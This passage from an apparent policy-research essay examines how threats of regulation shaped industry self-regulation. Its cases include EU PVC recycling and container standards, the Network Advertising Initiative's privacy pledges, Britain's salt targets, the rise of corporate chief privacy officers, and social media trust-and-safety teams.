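The materials explain the difference. Paper mills buy waste paper as a raw material, and it often costs less than new pulp, so a mill that promises to recycle more of it may profit from doing so anyway. Old PVC comes out of buildings as pipes, cables and window frames. Someone has to separate it from other waste, and it may contain additives such as lead that manufacturers no longer want. New PVC is also cheap, so a PVC maker that keeps its promise to recycle pays for it every year. As in the illustrative calculation of the firm's choice, a recurring cost is the first thing a firm cuts when the threat weakens.

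The paper agreement is weak evidence that the threat worked, because paper companies might have recycled nearly as much without any agreement, since the market rewarded them for it. The threat may have brought forward a public target, but little of the recycling that followed can be credited to it. The PVC agreement is more informative because companies had less reason to recycle PVC on their own, so an agreement should have made more of a difference. The threat got the PVC industry to make a promise but was not enough to make it follow through.

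Héritier and Eckert expected self-regulation to work better when public authorities had stronger means of controlling it. The PVC case fits that expectation. But officials who want such control usually have to involve a legislature, which can cause other problems.

### A threat that destroyed an agreement

*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes a case in which the European Commission threatened an industry that was already regulating itself, in this case over shipping containers, and the effort collapsed. The standard international container wastes space when it carries the pallets common in Europe, so European hauliers, railways and shipping companies had developed many others, most of them incompatible. Goods often had to change containers at a border, or between a train and a lorry, which made road transport more attractive and added to congestion and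 pollution.

Companies that specialised in combining road and rail transport had the most to gain from a common container. They met in a technical committee of CEN, the European standards body, and in May 1997 reached a preliminary agreement on two designs. The longer one held up to 33 pallets, while the comparable international container held 25.

In 2003 the Commission proposed to recognise this work as an official European standard. The standard would be voluntary, but the Commission hinted that it might later reward companies for adopting it or penalise those that didn't, and refused to say which. Rumours spread that companies with other containers would lose access to a subsidy programme or have to scrap those containers after a few years. Meyer, who interviewed 18 people involved, found that the industry took the threat very seriously because the Commission's transport department had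 a reputation for imposing legislation.

Companies that had ignored the committee now had a reason to join it. Road hauliers and the operators of barges and coastal ships wanted either a standard that suited them or no standard at all. Barge operators complained that many of their vessels could fit only three of the new containers side by side, compared with four of the old ones. The committee lost its consensus, and CEN never held a vote.

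The opponents could now also fight the proposal in the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission needed the consent of both under the procedure it had chosen to control the standard's content. Taking part in a technical committee requires a lot of money and expertise, but a trade association can lobby a parliament fairly cheaply. The Council dropped the proposal from its agenda after one round of discussion. The Parliament supported it but voted to make the container narrower so that it would fit into ocean-going ships, which meant it could no longer hold the pallets it was designed for. Inside the Commission, officials who preferred to leave the choice of transport to the market prevailed. In 2006 the Commission reinterpreted the existing limits on vehicle dimensions to allow a 45-foot container that had been slightly too long, which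 made the proposed standard uncompetitive. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008, leaving the industry with its incompatible containers and a looser size limit.

Meyer draws two lessons. First, some of the road–rail companies may have welcomed a law that imposed their own design on everyone else, whereas theories of the shadow of hierarchy assume that firms want above all to avoid legislation. Second, companies often agree only because those who would object do not take part. A threat raises the stakes, so the objectors join in, and each additional public body that must consent gives them another chance to block the result.

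This case calls for caution. Six years passed between the preliminary agreement and the Commission's proposal without a final standard, so the effort may already have been failing. A container standard also creates winners and losers among companies, which a uniform cut in pollution need not do. The closest parallel in environmental policy would be a rule that favours one company's technology. If a government threatened to make one chemical producer's safety system compulsory, its competitors would probably fight over the design long before discussing how much safety to require.

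The case also shows that a threat can be too specific. The PVC and paper companies could respond to the Commission with their own programmes, but the container companies faced possible enforcement of an existing design. For those that disliked the design, the easiest response was to defeat it.

### Following through

Most of these studies track what happened after an industry made a promise. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which individual facilities keep their promises, using data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Under an EPA policy, a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violations can receive a lower penalty. Short and Toffel treated a facility's use of this policy as a commitment to police itself, then examined whether its compliance improved.

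Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through.

The finding on surveillance is consistent with the cases of PVC recycling and Responsible Care, where companies made large promises with little outside checking. It also suggests that surveillance can reduce free riding, because a plant manager who knows that inspectors visit her competitor as often as her own plant has less reason to fear that honest compliance will put her at a disadvantage.

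The finding on explicit threats is harder to reconcile with the idea that stronger threats produce better self-regulation. Short and Toffel suggest that managers who choose to police their plant may regard it as their own responsibility, while managers under pressure may do only what will make the pressure stop. Alternatively, the threats may have done no harm. If regulators mostly threaten companies that would never have volunteered, those companies can perform worse than unthreatened ones even if the threat improved every one of them. Short and Toffel allowed for past compliance, but a company's record doesn't fully reflect its attitude. If the second explanation is right, a regulator who stopped making threats would get fewer commitments, and their quality would not improve.

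Their evidence also concerns penalties under a law that Congress had already passed. A company that fears a fine for last year's emissions can't remove the law by promising to improve, and the inspectors will still come next year. A promise might be enough to stop a bill, however, and a legislature that has dropped one may not return to the subject for a decade.

Neither Short and Toffel nor the other pollution studies measured the standing of environmental staff. Short and Toffel's results would make sense if facilities that volunteered already had managers who wanted to find violations, and if regular inspections gave those managers a reason their superiors had to take seriously every year. But executives who feared fines and never consulted their environmental staff could have produced the same results.

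## Online advertising and salt in food: pledges after the threat passed

In the late 1990s, American companies that collected personal data online were not subject to a general privacy law but faced the prospect of one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could ask Congress to pass it. In 1998 the FTC put off deciding whether to do so and urged companies to develop effective programmes of their own (FTC, 1999). A year later, most of the commissioners still wanted to give self-regulation more time (FTC, 2000).

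In May 2000 the agency stopped waiting and asked Congress to make consumer websites tell visitors what they collected, offer them a choice, let them see their data and keep it secure. The threat was serious, but the commission was not united behind it. Two of the five commissioners disagreed with at least part of the report, according to InternetNews' *FTC Recommends Privacy Legislation*.

### What the advertising networks promised

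Advertising networks place ads on many websites. They used cookies, small files stored in a visitor's browser, to track the browser across those sites and build a profile of its user's interests. The FTC invited the networks to discuss self-regulation in the spring of 1999, and that November they announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at an FTC workshop.

Nine companies signed its principles in July 2000. According to *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), they promised not to target ads using identifiable data about sensitive medical or financial matters or sexual behaviour. They also promised not to attach a person's name to browsing records they had already collected anonymously unless that person agreed first. Anyone could refuse targeting by accepting an "opt-out cookie", a file that marked their browser as one the network should not target. Either an independent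 body would enforce the rules, or the companies would submit to audits and publish the results.

The commissioners unanimously applauded the principles, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Issues Report on Online Profiling* (2000), but the agency still asked for a law. The signatories accounted for over 90 percent of the industry by revenue and ads served. The FTC argued that only a law could bind the rest, along with newcomers and companies that later dropped out. Swindle, the only commissioner to dissent, wanted to give industry initiatives and new technology a chance first (*Swindle Statement on FTC Online Profiling Report to Congress*, 2000).

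Congress did not pass the law, and in October 2001 the FTC stopped asking for it. Its new chairman, Timothy Muris, said the agency would enforce existing laws more strictly instead, a change that CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001) called a reversal of Clinton-era policy. According to Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001), he thought that privacy notices were wasteful, that a law should not single out online data, and that imposing new costs on a slowing internet economy was unwise. He also planned to increase the agency's privacy resources by 50 percent.

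So the threat of a statute receded while the threat of enforcement grew. Enforcement affects a voluntary code differently, because the FTC often polices privacy by treating a broken promise as deception, so extra enforcement most affects companies that have made promises. Leaving the NAI was one way for a company to reduce the number of promises it could break. Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* reported a related complaint from privacy groups and some of Muris's fellow commissioners that, without a new law, companies that had already adopted good practices would be at a disadvantage.

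### Who stayed

The NAI's website did not keep a list of past members, so Dixon reconstructed one from archived copies of its pages. Associate members, a category the NAI created in 2002, did not have to follow the principles.

| Date | Full members | Associate members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1999 | 10 | 0 |
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
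| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 |

Membership fell from nine signatories to two, but much of the fall came too soon after the threat passed to be clearly a response to it. Only five members remained a month after Muris's speech, and one of those, MatchLogic, was listed as suspended. Companies may have seen the change coming when a new president took office in January 2001, but the dot-com crash, which was closing advertising networks or forcing them to merge, explains this early part of the fall at least as well. Some of the names also overlapped. NetGravity was a division of DoubleClick, and 24/7 Media and Real Media, listed separately in 2000, had become one company by 2004.

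By November 2002, two of the 2001 members, 24/7 Media and L90, had become associates, which let them keep their connection with the NAI without being bound by its rules. The crash explains this change less well, because both companies still existed. They may have been short of money, but if so they chose to cut spending on privacy.

A count of companies can also exaggerate the decline. DoubleClick, one of the largest networks, never left, so the two members in 2002 could have served a much larger share of ads than their share of companies. Dixon says that the NAI apparently never represented a majority of the industry after 2000. This is hard to reconcile with the FTC's figure of 90 percent unless she is counting companies and the FTC was counting revenue.

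Membership rose again, but the rise began too early for the renewed threat to explain all of it. Membership reached eight in 2006, a year before the FTC held another workshop on targeted advertising in November 2007. Dixon writes that several companies joined, or said they would, once the FTC had scheduled the workshop. Her own list has two additions between May and August 2007, and one of them, AlmondNet, had previously been an associate. At an industry conference that July, the advertising expert Alan Chapell estimated that at least 50 companies were offering behavioural targeting and about 10 were full members.

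The larger revival came after the workshop. The NAI proposed new principles in April 2008 and adopted a new code that December. By May 2013 it had more than 90 members. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) attributes the revival to the FTC's renewed interest. The rapid growth of online advertising could also account for many of the new members, but it is a weaker explanation for why the NAI rewrote its principles within months of the workshop after leaving them unchanged for more than seven years.

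Enforcement had declined more steadily than membership. The NAI had hired TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, to handle complaints. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported 30 incoming complaints, all about opt-out cookies. From January 2003 it published only the complaints it had resolved. In 2005 it began publishing only their total, and from September 2006 it published nothing about the NAI. TRUSTe was an associate member of the NAI in 2005. Dixon found no public evidence that anyone had carried out the promised audits.

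### The other privacy bodies

The Individual Reference Services Group was older than the NAI. Its members, including Acxiom, LexisNexis and the three large credit bureaus, sold information used to identify and locate people. They announced the group at an FTC workshop in June 1997 and agreed to restrict the sale of non-public information and to undergo yearly reviews. The FTC advised Congress to give them a chance to show that the scheme worked.

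The group closed in September 2001. Its lawyer, Ron Plesser, said it made no sense to keep a self-regulatory programme now that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial privacy, regulated the information. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive, because the Act covers financial institutions and was already almost two years old. They say the members no longer felt threatened and had lost interest in paying for the group.

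That seems too harsh. Plesser said the Act regulated the information, and some of it did come from credit bureaus. The group had sued to overturn the rules restricting such data. It lost in April 2001, in *Individual Reference Services Group v. FTC*, and companies had to comply with the rules from July. But the Act did not cover everything the members sold, so some of their promises lapsed without a law to replace them. Legal duties and a weaker threat of regulation could both have made the group seem not worth its cost.

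Gellman and Dixon review five bodies that industry founded in this wave. In 2001 the Privacy Leadership Initiative, whose members included IBM and Ford, announced a publicity campaign costing at least $30 million, and in 2002 it handed over its work. The Online Privacy Alliance did little after 2001, although its website remained. BBBOnline, a certification programme run by the Better Business Bureaus, stopped taking applications in 2007. The reference services group had also gone by 2011, when only the NAI, which had nearly disappeared, was still an active self-regulator. Gellman and Dixon's count leaves out TRUSTe, which survived by becoming a for-profit company in 2008.

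The two main accounts both come from the World Privacy Forum, a consumer research group that Dixon directs. She submitted the 2007 report to the FTC as testimony, and she was arguing against self-regulation. Her membership lists deserve more trust than her judgments about motives, because they come from archived pages that others can check. But the lists cover only companies, so they can't show whether privacy staff lost influence when their employers stopped being members.

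### The NAI's defence and its 2025 framework

NAI's *Press Releases* support a more favourable account, at least of the period after 2008. The organisation has published compliance reports since 2009, extended its rules to mobile apps in 2013 and had more than 100 members in 2022. In the NAI's (2026) announcement of its latest annual report, its president, Leigh Freund, argued that its value was "stronger than ever" after 25 years. The NAI reported more than 70 privacy reviews of members in the latest cycle. This record counters the charge that the NAI existed only on paper, though a self-regulator's own reports are weak evidence of how strict it is.

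The NAI paused enforcement of its code in July 2023, and in March 2025 it announced a framework meant to help members understand and follow the law (NAI 2025). The old code had always required members to let people opt out of ads based on their activity across different sites. Under the framework, members must offer this only where a law requires it, according to MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead*. Nineteen states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, and Freund said, "We didn't want to be a 51st state law."

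This is a reasonable way to avoid conflicting rules, but it leaves gaps. MediaPost points out that the laws of Tennessee, Iowa and Indiana do not appear to let people refuse ads based on pseudonymous data, meaning data kept separate from anything that identifies the person. People there, and in states without a privacy law, can no longer rely on the NAI's code for that choice. Companies had left the NAI in 2001 as the prospect of a law faded, whereas the NAI gave up its separate requirements in 2025 because states had passed laws, even though those laws did not cover everyone the code had covered.

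### Salt in British food

Britain's salt programme is a useful comparison because researchers measured how much salt people ate, whereas the advertising record mostly shows which companies had joined. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency (FSA), a government body independent of ministers, set out to cut average intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010. In 2006 it published targets for 85 types of food. It tracked the salt content of products and tested urine from national samples of people, since most of the salt people eat leaves the body in urine. Between 2004 and 2011, salt fell by 57 percent in breakfast cereals and 25 percent in sweet biscuits, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*. The targets were voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to make them compulsory.

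In 2011 the government moved to the Public Health Responsibility Deal. Companies chose which pledges to sign and reported their own progress to the Department of Health. They kept the FSA's targets for 2012, but after that industry partners set the targets themselves.

Researchers compared the two periods using an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the years before a change and another to the years after it. Between 2003 and 2010, average daily salt intake in England fell by 0.20 grams a year among men and 0.12 among women. From 2011 to 2014, it fell by 0.11 and 0.07 grams a year, so the yearly fall was more than 40 percent smaller for both. *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) also estimated a yearly fall of 0.175 grams between 2003 and 2007, so the evidence for the earlier trend does not depend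 on a single set of surveys.

The researchers then used a simulated population to estimate the slowdown's effect on health. If salt intake had kept falling at the earlier rate, England would have had about 9,900 fewer cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 fewer cases of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. They projected a further 26,000 cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025 if the Deal continued unchanged. But salt reduction may get harder once companies have made the easy changes. When the researchers allowed for some slowing without the Deal, their estimate of extra cardiovascular cases up to 2018 fell to 6,100.

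The evidence for the slowdown itself is thin. Only two of the main surveys came after the change, in 2011 and 2014, and the Deal began in 2011. Each survey sampled different people, and there was no comparison group. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, the physiologist Alun Hughes called the work good quality but said nobody can verify what would have happened under the old policy. Tom Sanders, a nutrition scientist who has consulted for food companies, found some of the assumptions questionable and the estimated benefits surprisingly large. He suggested progress had stalled partly because many consumers dislike unsalted food.

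Even if the Deal did slow progress, the study cannot show that the weaker threat was responsible, because the government had also changed who set the targets and who checked them.

### Which measures lasted

Changes to recipes lasted better than memberships. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* found that British sodium intake fell by 16 percent between 2008/09 and 2016/17, and that changes in the products accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the fall in the saltiness of what people ate. This fits the prediction that firms keep what they have already paid for. Once a bakery has developed a less salty loaf and its customers have got used to it, the bakery has little reason to put the salt back. The NAI's opt-out cookie also took little work to maintain once the networks had built it, and the NAI did not discontinue its cookie-based tool until 15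 September 2025 (Loeb & Loeb, *The NAI Sunsets Its Legacy Opt-Out Tools*, 2025). Detailed complaint reports, which take work every month, ended much sooner.

Outside monitoring has a mixed record. BBBOnline checked its members more thoroughly than most privacy programmes of its time, and Gellman and Dixon suspect that its strictness kept companies away. Companies can also escape a programme's inspectors by leaving the programme, but the FSA could test the public's urine and the food on supermarket shelves whether or not manufacturers cooperated. Urine surveys continued under the Responsibility Deal, but they did not prevent the slowdown they recorded.

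A renewed threat best explains the NAI's new code in 2008, but not the members the NAI gained between 2004 and 2006. It also isn't needed to explain why DoubleClick stayed throughout, because the pressure on that company had not passed. The FTC had investigated DoubleClick in 2000 over a plan to attach names to browsing records, and the company settled a privacy investigation by ten states in August 2002.

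## Chief privacy officers under vague rules

While advertising networks were abandoning their privacy pledges, large American companies were creating the senior job of chief privacy officer. A chief privacy officer advises a company on what it may do with personal data, and sometimes makes that decision. The job barely existed in 2000. A decade later, some chief privacy officers belonged to top management and directed hundreds of colleagues, although Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

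Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley set out to explain this in the paper *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) and the book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They argue that a vague law with an active enforcer made companies depend on in-house experts, who gained authority as a result. The pressure came mostly from a law already in force, so companies could not prevent it by pledging to regulate themselves.

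### The interviews

The American research drew on interviews with the chief privacy officers of nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. Bamberger and Mulligan asked academics, lawyers, regulators, journalists, consultants and campaigners who the leaders in the field were, then interviewed the people they named. Most worked for large companies, but their industries and backgrounds varied. The interviews usually lasted about two hours, and the researchers also studied organisation charts and internal procedures.

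*Privacy in Europe* (2013) extended the work to Germany, France and Spain, and the book added Britain. The researchers told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that by then they had conducted more than 100 interviews, including some with regulators and with engineers at the same companies.

They compared their findings with a study of seven American firms that the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published in 1994. Smith found that executives left privacy to mid-level managers who had no expertise and dealt with problems as they came up. The firms lacked some important policies and ignored others they had.

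### From a vague standard to authority inside the firm

American law forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices without listing them, and the FTC enforces that ban. A broken privacy promise counts as deception, but unfairness is harder to recognise. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, the FTC increasingly acted against uses of data that it considered unfair even when the company had partly disclosed them, so a lawyer could no longer protect the company just by adding a paragraph to the privacy policy. Courts did little to clarify the standard, because nearly all the cases ended in settlements. Solove and Hartzog point out in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that companies read the settlements for guidance.

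The statute doesn't make clear whether a new product is allowed, so an executive who asks needs someone to forecast how the FTC, the press and customers will react. One privacy officer recalled that the bosses had asked for a "wonderful privacy program" and left the officer to tell them what that meant.

The officers in the American study spent about half their time with people outside the company, including officials, campaigners and privacy officers at other firms. Bamberger and Mulligan call them "boundary-spanning" professionals and think this outside contact is the source of their power. A product manager can dispute a colleague's opinion about what is fair to customers more easily than a colleague's first-hand account of which practices worried officials at last month's FTC workshop.

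This expertise gave the officers staff and access to executives and boards. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and about 300 more who handled it within their business units. Another had 30 to 40 full-time and 400 part-time privacy workers. In some companies these employees helped design products from the start. One firm made managers pass privacy "checkpoints" during development and answer a changing set of questions about what their product did with data. The officers also tried to make business executives responsible for the results. One officer said the privacy team existed to help the business comply, but the team could send in the auditors if it heard bad news.

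The officers' position grew stronger still when forty-five states passed laws requiring companies to tell people if a security breach had exposed their data. Lapses that outsiders would once have missed became news, and boards started asking about them. The officers also gained strength by forming a profession. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) had more than 12,000 members by 2013. One officer said that a request for $500,000 to research opt-in consent would have failed, because few colleagues understood the subject, but that companies such as Microsoft and Procter & Gamble shared what they had learned. Another thought companies shared so freely because protecting data was worth more to the industry as a whole than to any single firm, much as chemical companies had reason to care about one another's accidents.

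### Why detailed rules can produce weaker officers

Bamberger and Mulligan found the strongest privacy officers in the United States and Germany, and weaker ones in France, Spain and Britain. This surprised them, because people usually see American and German privacy law as opposite extremes.

French regulation had relied from the start on licensing, registration and detailed rules. The Spanish regulator used well-publicised penalties to enforce formal requirements. In both countries the regulator decided what privacy required, and companies mainly needed someone to file the right documents. Checking that a database is registered gives an officer no obvious reason to attend a meeting about whether to build it. Spanish companies usually gave this work to a central legal staff who had little to do with product design.

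Research on organisations suggests that detailed rules also lead people to treat a rule as the goal when it was meant as a means. The interviews contain a possible example. German officers said they could and did comply with the law, while French and Spanish officers often said full compliance was impossible. A French officer who had worked in the other countries thought that by "compliance" the Germans meant a continuing programme, much like a company's ethics programme, while the others meant a set of formalities.

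Germany does not fit the theory perfectly. Its law is much more detailed than the American standard. It also requires companies above a certain size to appoint a data protection officer, and it protects that officer's job security and access to the board. Bamberger and Mulligan reply that the law still needed interpretation and that German regulators mostly gave advice and could not issue binding regulations. German officers also had allies in the works councils, elected bodies of employees whose agreement a company needs before it can monitor its staff. The claim that vague laws make strong officers therefore has to be narrowed. For an officer to be strong, the rules must leave the company enough open questions to need an expert, and somebody outside the officer's department must care about the answers.

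Germany is also not a fully independent second case. German officers told the researchers that they had modelled their role on that of their American counterparts, whom they knew through professional networks, so the two countries may resemble each other partly because one copied the other. Britain is hard to fit into the comparison because its privacy officers came from lower levels of management, yet the book's summary gives only France and Spain as examples of rule-bound countries.

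### What the mechanism needed

The best-supported condition is an active enforcer, without which companies can easily ignore an unclear law. American privacy law was also vague in 1994, and Smith blamed the vagueness for the neglect he found, because companies did nothing until someone outside forced them to act. The FTC did not start applying its general consumer-protection powers to personal data until 1995.

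In Spain, enforcement alone gave privacy officers little say over products. Companies faced real fines and consumer groups that publicised their failures. But the groups mostly wanted penalties for missing formalities, such as undocumented consent, and companies regarded them as opportunists. Spain seems to have lacked an open standard, which would have required companies to ask whether their conduct was acceptable rather than only check that their paperwork was complete.

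Visible failures appear to have mattered most in Germany. Its privacy legislation dates from 1977, but the officers said their role had reached its full strength only recently, although the requirement to appoint them had not changed. In *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar*, Mulligan and Bamberger attribute the change to higher fines and new breach-notification laws, which brought bad publicity that works councils and consumer groups could use.

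The evidence that officers need a profession outside the firm is weaker. Officers in every country credited their professional associations, which had grown strong in France, Spain and Germany only two or three years before the study. But fines, publicity and breach laws were increasing in the same period, so the comparison cannot separate the associations' effect from theirs.

### Did the study only find the successes?

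Interviews with acknowledged leaders can't show how an ordinary company behaves, and Bamberger and Mulligan say theirs were not meant to. The officers were also describing their own importance, which most people would overstate. The more serious problem is that the FTC's standard applied across most of the economy, so it can't explain why one retailer has a powerful privacy officer and its competitor has none. Interviews at only the first retailer wouldn't reveal that difference.

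The best reply is that the researchers chose their interviewees the same way in every country. Even the acknowledged leaders in France and Spain had less authority than those in the United States, so choosing leaders does not by itself explain the national differences. It could explain part of them, since the United States has more large data companies to choose from. In a foreword to *EU Personal Data Protection in Policy and Practice*, Bamberger and Mulligan report that this later study confirmed their results for Britain, Germany and France. It adds no support for their American findings.

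### Did the authority reach the engineers?

Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, wondered why products such as Snapchat and Uber's app seemed to be designed with so little care for personal data if privacy officers had become so powerful. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers, programmers and lawyers at large technology companies, app makers and start-ups, and observed product development.

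Many of the people Waldman interviewed thought privacy meant giving users notice, or that it was another word for encryption. Few engineers remembered a one-to-one meeting with a lawyer or privacy specialist about their work, though some had attended short assemblies on security. Waldman accepts that chief privacy officers may set policy and have the attention of executives, but engineers build the product, and their idea of privacy is the one that ends up in it.

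Some of the disagreement may come from the samples. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the best large companies, while Waldman included start-ups that may not have had a privacy officer. His results were also preliminary. He found that companies that had been the target of strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into their products. That fits Bamberger and Mulligan's claim that enforcement gives privacy staff more influence, although a company under investigation might also change its products because its executives or lawyers ordered it.

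Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound*, is harsher and draws on 125 interviews over four years. According to a review in Jotwell, he found that companies limit the influence of privacy employees and redirect their work to help extract data. On this account, a large privacy department can be a sign that the company finds it useful for extracting data.

The two sides also disagree about vague law. Waldman thinks vague clauses let companies obey the law without changing much, and he wants outright bans on some practices, as ZDNET reports. Both views could be right, because one is about the privacy officer's standing and the other is about protecting the public. A ban on facial recognition would leave a privacy officer with little to interpret and might reduce her standing, but it might still protect the public better than a powerful officer who has to argue against the technology one product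 at a time.

### Offices that shield the firm

Two decades earlier, Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, had described a less flattering result of vague law. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, her 1992 article was about American employment discrimination law, which did not clearly define "discrimination", so employers had to decide for themselves what the word meant and how to measure their compliance.

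Many employers responded with visible structures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These showed good faith, whether or not they changed who was hired or promoted. In later work, Edelman and her colleagues argued that courts came to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment. Employers had thus helped shape the legal standard that was supposed to control them, a process scholars call legal endogeneity. A company accused of discrimination could cite its office and procedures in its defense, and the office protected the company more than the employees. Grover notes in *Encoding Privacy* that Waldman has applied the same idea to privacy law.

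In both Edelman's account of symbolic compliance and Bamberger and Mulligan's account of empowered officers, a company first responds to a vague law by hiring someone to interpret it. The existence of a privacy officer therefore doesn't favor either account. Neither does a large staff or a place in top management, since a company that wants to impress a regulator would provide those too. The accounts differ over what happens when the officer objects to something profitable.

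Bamberger and Mulligan answer that outsiders kept checking on companies. Campaign groups could bring complaints to the FTC, and the agency did not treat disclosure as a complete defence. An office can shield a company only while regulators and courts accept it as proof of good conduct. Their answer is reasonable as long as the regulator stays sceptical, but Edelman describes how courts stopped being sceptical.

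Their best example of a costly decision comes from Yahoo. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. Members of Congress condemned Yahoo's leaders at a hearing, and lawsuits followed. Several years later the company fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customer data. In the interview with Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan stress that the law had not changed in between. Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and money and had started a human rights programme. Their explanation is plausible, but executives whom Congress had publicly humiliated also had their own reasons to resist the next government demand.

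### Budgets, staff and AI duties in 2025 and 2026

Privacy work has since become a routine corporate function, but its resources have stopped growing at many organisations. The median privacy budget in the IAPP's surveys was $375,000 for the third year in a row (*Privacy Governance Report 2024 Infographic*, 2024), so it fell after inflation.

The pressure on privacy budgets and staff appears to have continued. ISACA (2026), a professional association for technology governance and security workers, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals. Forty-three percent said their privacy budget was underfunded, and 65 percent found their job more stressful than five years earlier. Teams had shrunk, and half of the respondents expected a smaller budget in the next 12 months, while only 22 percent expected a larger one. Yet 56 percent said their board gave privacy adequate priority, so attention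 from the board does not reliably bring money.

Board support seems to help privacy teams. IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard* describes a survey in which 29 percent of respondents whose boards gave privacy adequate priority expected a budget increase, compared with 14 percent of the others. Respondents at organisations with a chief privacy officer were also more likely to say that their board gave privacy enough priority. This may be because the officer persuaded the board, or because a board that already cared about privacy created the job.

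Cisco, which sells networking and security products, reports higher privacy spending. According to BriefGlance's *AI Drives 90% of Firms to Expand Privacy Programs* (2026), 38 percent of the organisations in Cisco's study had spent at least $5 million on privacy in the past year, up from 14 percent in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a median budget of $375,000. Cisco's sample probably contains larger organisations, and its figure may include spending on data systems that a privacy team would not count as its own. A company can spend heavily on such systems while its privacy staff shrinks.

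In a 2005 survey by the IAPP and the Ponemon Institute, 42 percent of privacy professionals said their department reported directly to a top executive, and 25 percent said it reported to the general counsel. In Europe, about 70 percent of organisations had at least one data protection officer in 2024, according to the IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*. The General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint one, so the figure does not show whether executives listen to these officers.

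Artificial intelligence has meanwhile changed the job. In the same IAPP survey, 80 percent of respondents had received duties beyond privacy, and 68 percent of those, more than half of all respondents, had taken on AI governance, which means setting and checking a company's rules for its use of AI. Under Bamberger and Mulligan's mechanism, this should raise privacy officers' standing, because the law on AI is unsettled and companies need someone to interpret it. But privacy officers now face more competition for the role. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which found 77 percent of organisations working on AI governance, lists legal, security, information technology and ethics teams alongside privacy. An expert gains less authority when several other departments claim the same expertise. And if the budget stays flat, the hours a privacy team spends on AI come out of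 its older work.

The FTC has also become more cautious about its own powers. AdExchanger's *FTC Consumer Protection Chief* reports that Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's current head of consumer protection, rejects the idea that the ban on unfair and deceptive practices amounts to a general privacy law. If fear of the FTC gave American privacy officers their leverage, they should now be losing some of it. The budget figures don't yet show this, since the median had already stopped growing by 2024, before the agency's leadership changed. ITPro's *26 percent of privacy professionals expect a material privacy breach in 2026* quotes an ISACA executive who describes the same combination of more risk and fewer resources across Europe, where the FTC is not the main regulator. General cost-cutting probably explains at least part of the decline.

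## Trust-and-safety teams at social media companies

American privacy officers had the backing of an existing law, whereas trust-and-safety teams at American social media companies grew mainly under the prospect of laws, most of which Congress never passed. The teams' work later became a political liability.

Most trust-and-safety staff are content moderators, who decide whether a post breaks the rules, and most moderators work for contractors. A smaller group of specialists writes the rules, builds software that detects violations, investigates networks of fake accounts and answers requests from the police and courts. Because this group is small, a company can lay off most of it while its total headcount barely changes. X, formerly Twitter, says in its European transparency report for April to September 2024 that a moderator checks a reported post against the company's own rules and then,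 if it passes, against local law. Doubtful cases go to policy or legal specialists, and the hardest go to in-house lawyers.

### Growth after 2016

Russian operatives used Facebook, Twitter and Google's services to reach American voters before the 2016 election. In the autumn of 2017, lawyers for the three companies had to explain this to congressional committees. Facebook promised to double the number of people working on safety and security from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018. It later claimed to have had more than 30,000 by then, and 40,000 in 2021. Google said that in 2018 it would have more than 10,000 people dealing with content that might break its rules.

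These figures all come from the companies, and they count employees together with contractors, and moderators together with security engineers. Facebook's safety count also grew more slowly than the company did, rising by about a third between 2018 and 2021 while the number of employees doubled.

Some of the new rules closely followed a bill. In October 2017 three senators introduced the Honest Ads Act, which would have required platforms to disclose who paid for political advertising. Facebook announced its own disclosure plan the same month and opened a public archive of political ads in May 2018. The bill never passed. This looks like an attempt to forestall legislation, although Facebook had endorsed the bill by then, and the scandal gave it reason enough to act.

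Germany went further by passing the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in 2017. It gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts after a complaint, and usually a week for less obvious cases. Companies could be fined up to €50 million for systematic failures. By 2018, according to press reports, about 1,200 people were moderating for Facebook in Germany. Facebook was hiring moderators everywhere at the time, so the law doesn't account for all of them, but a 24-hour deadline is difficult to meet without enough German speakers on duty.

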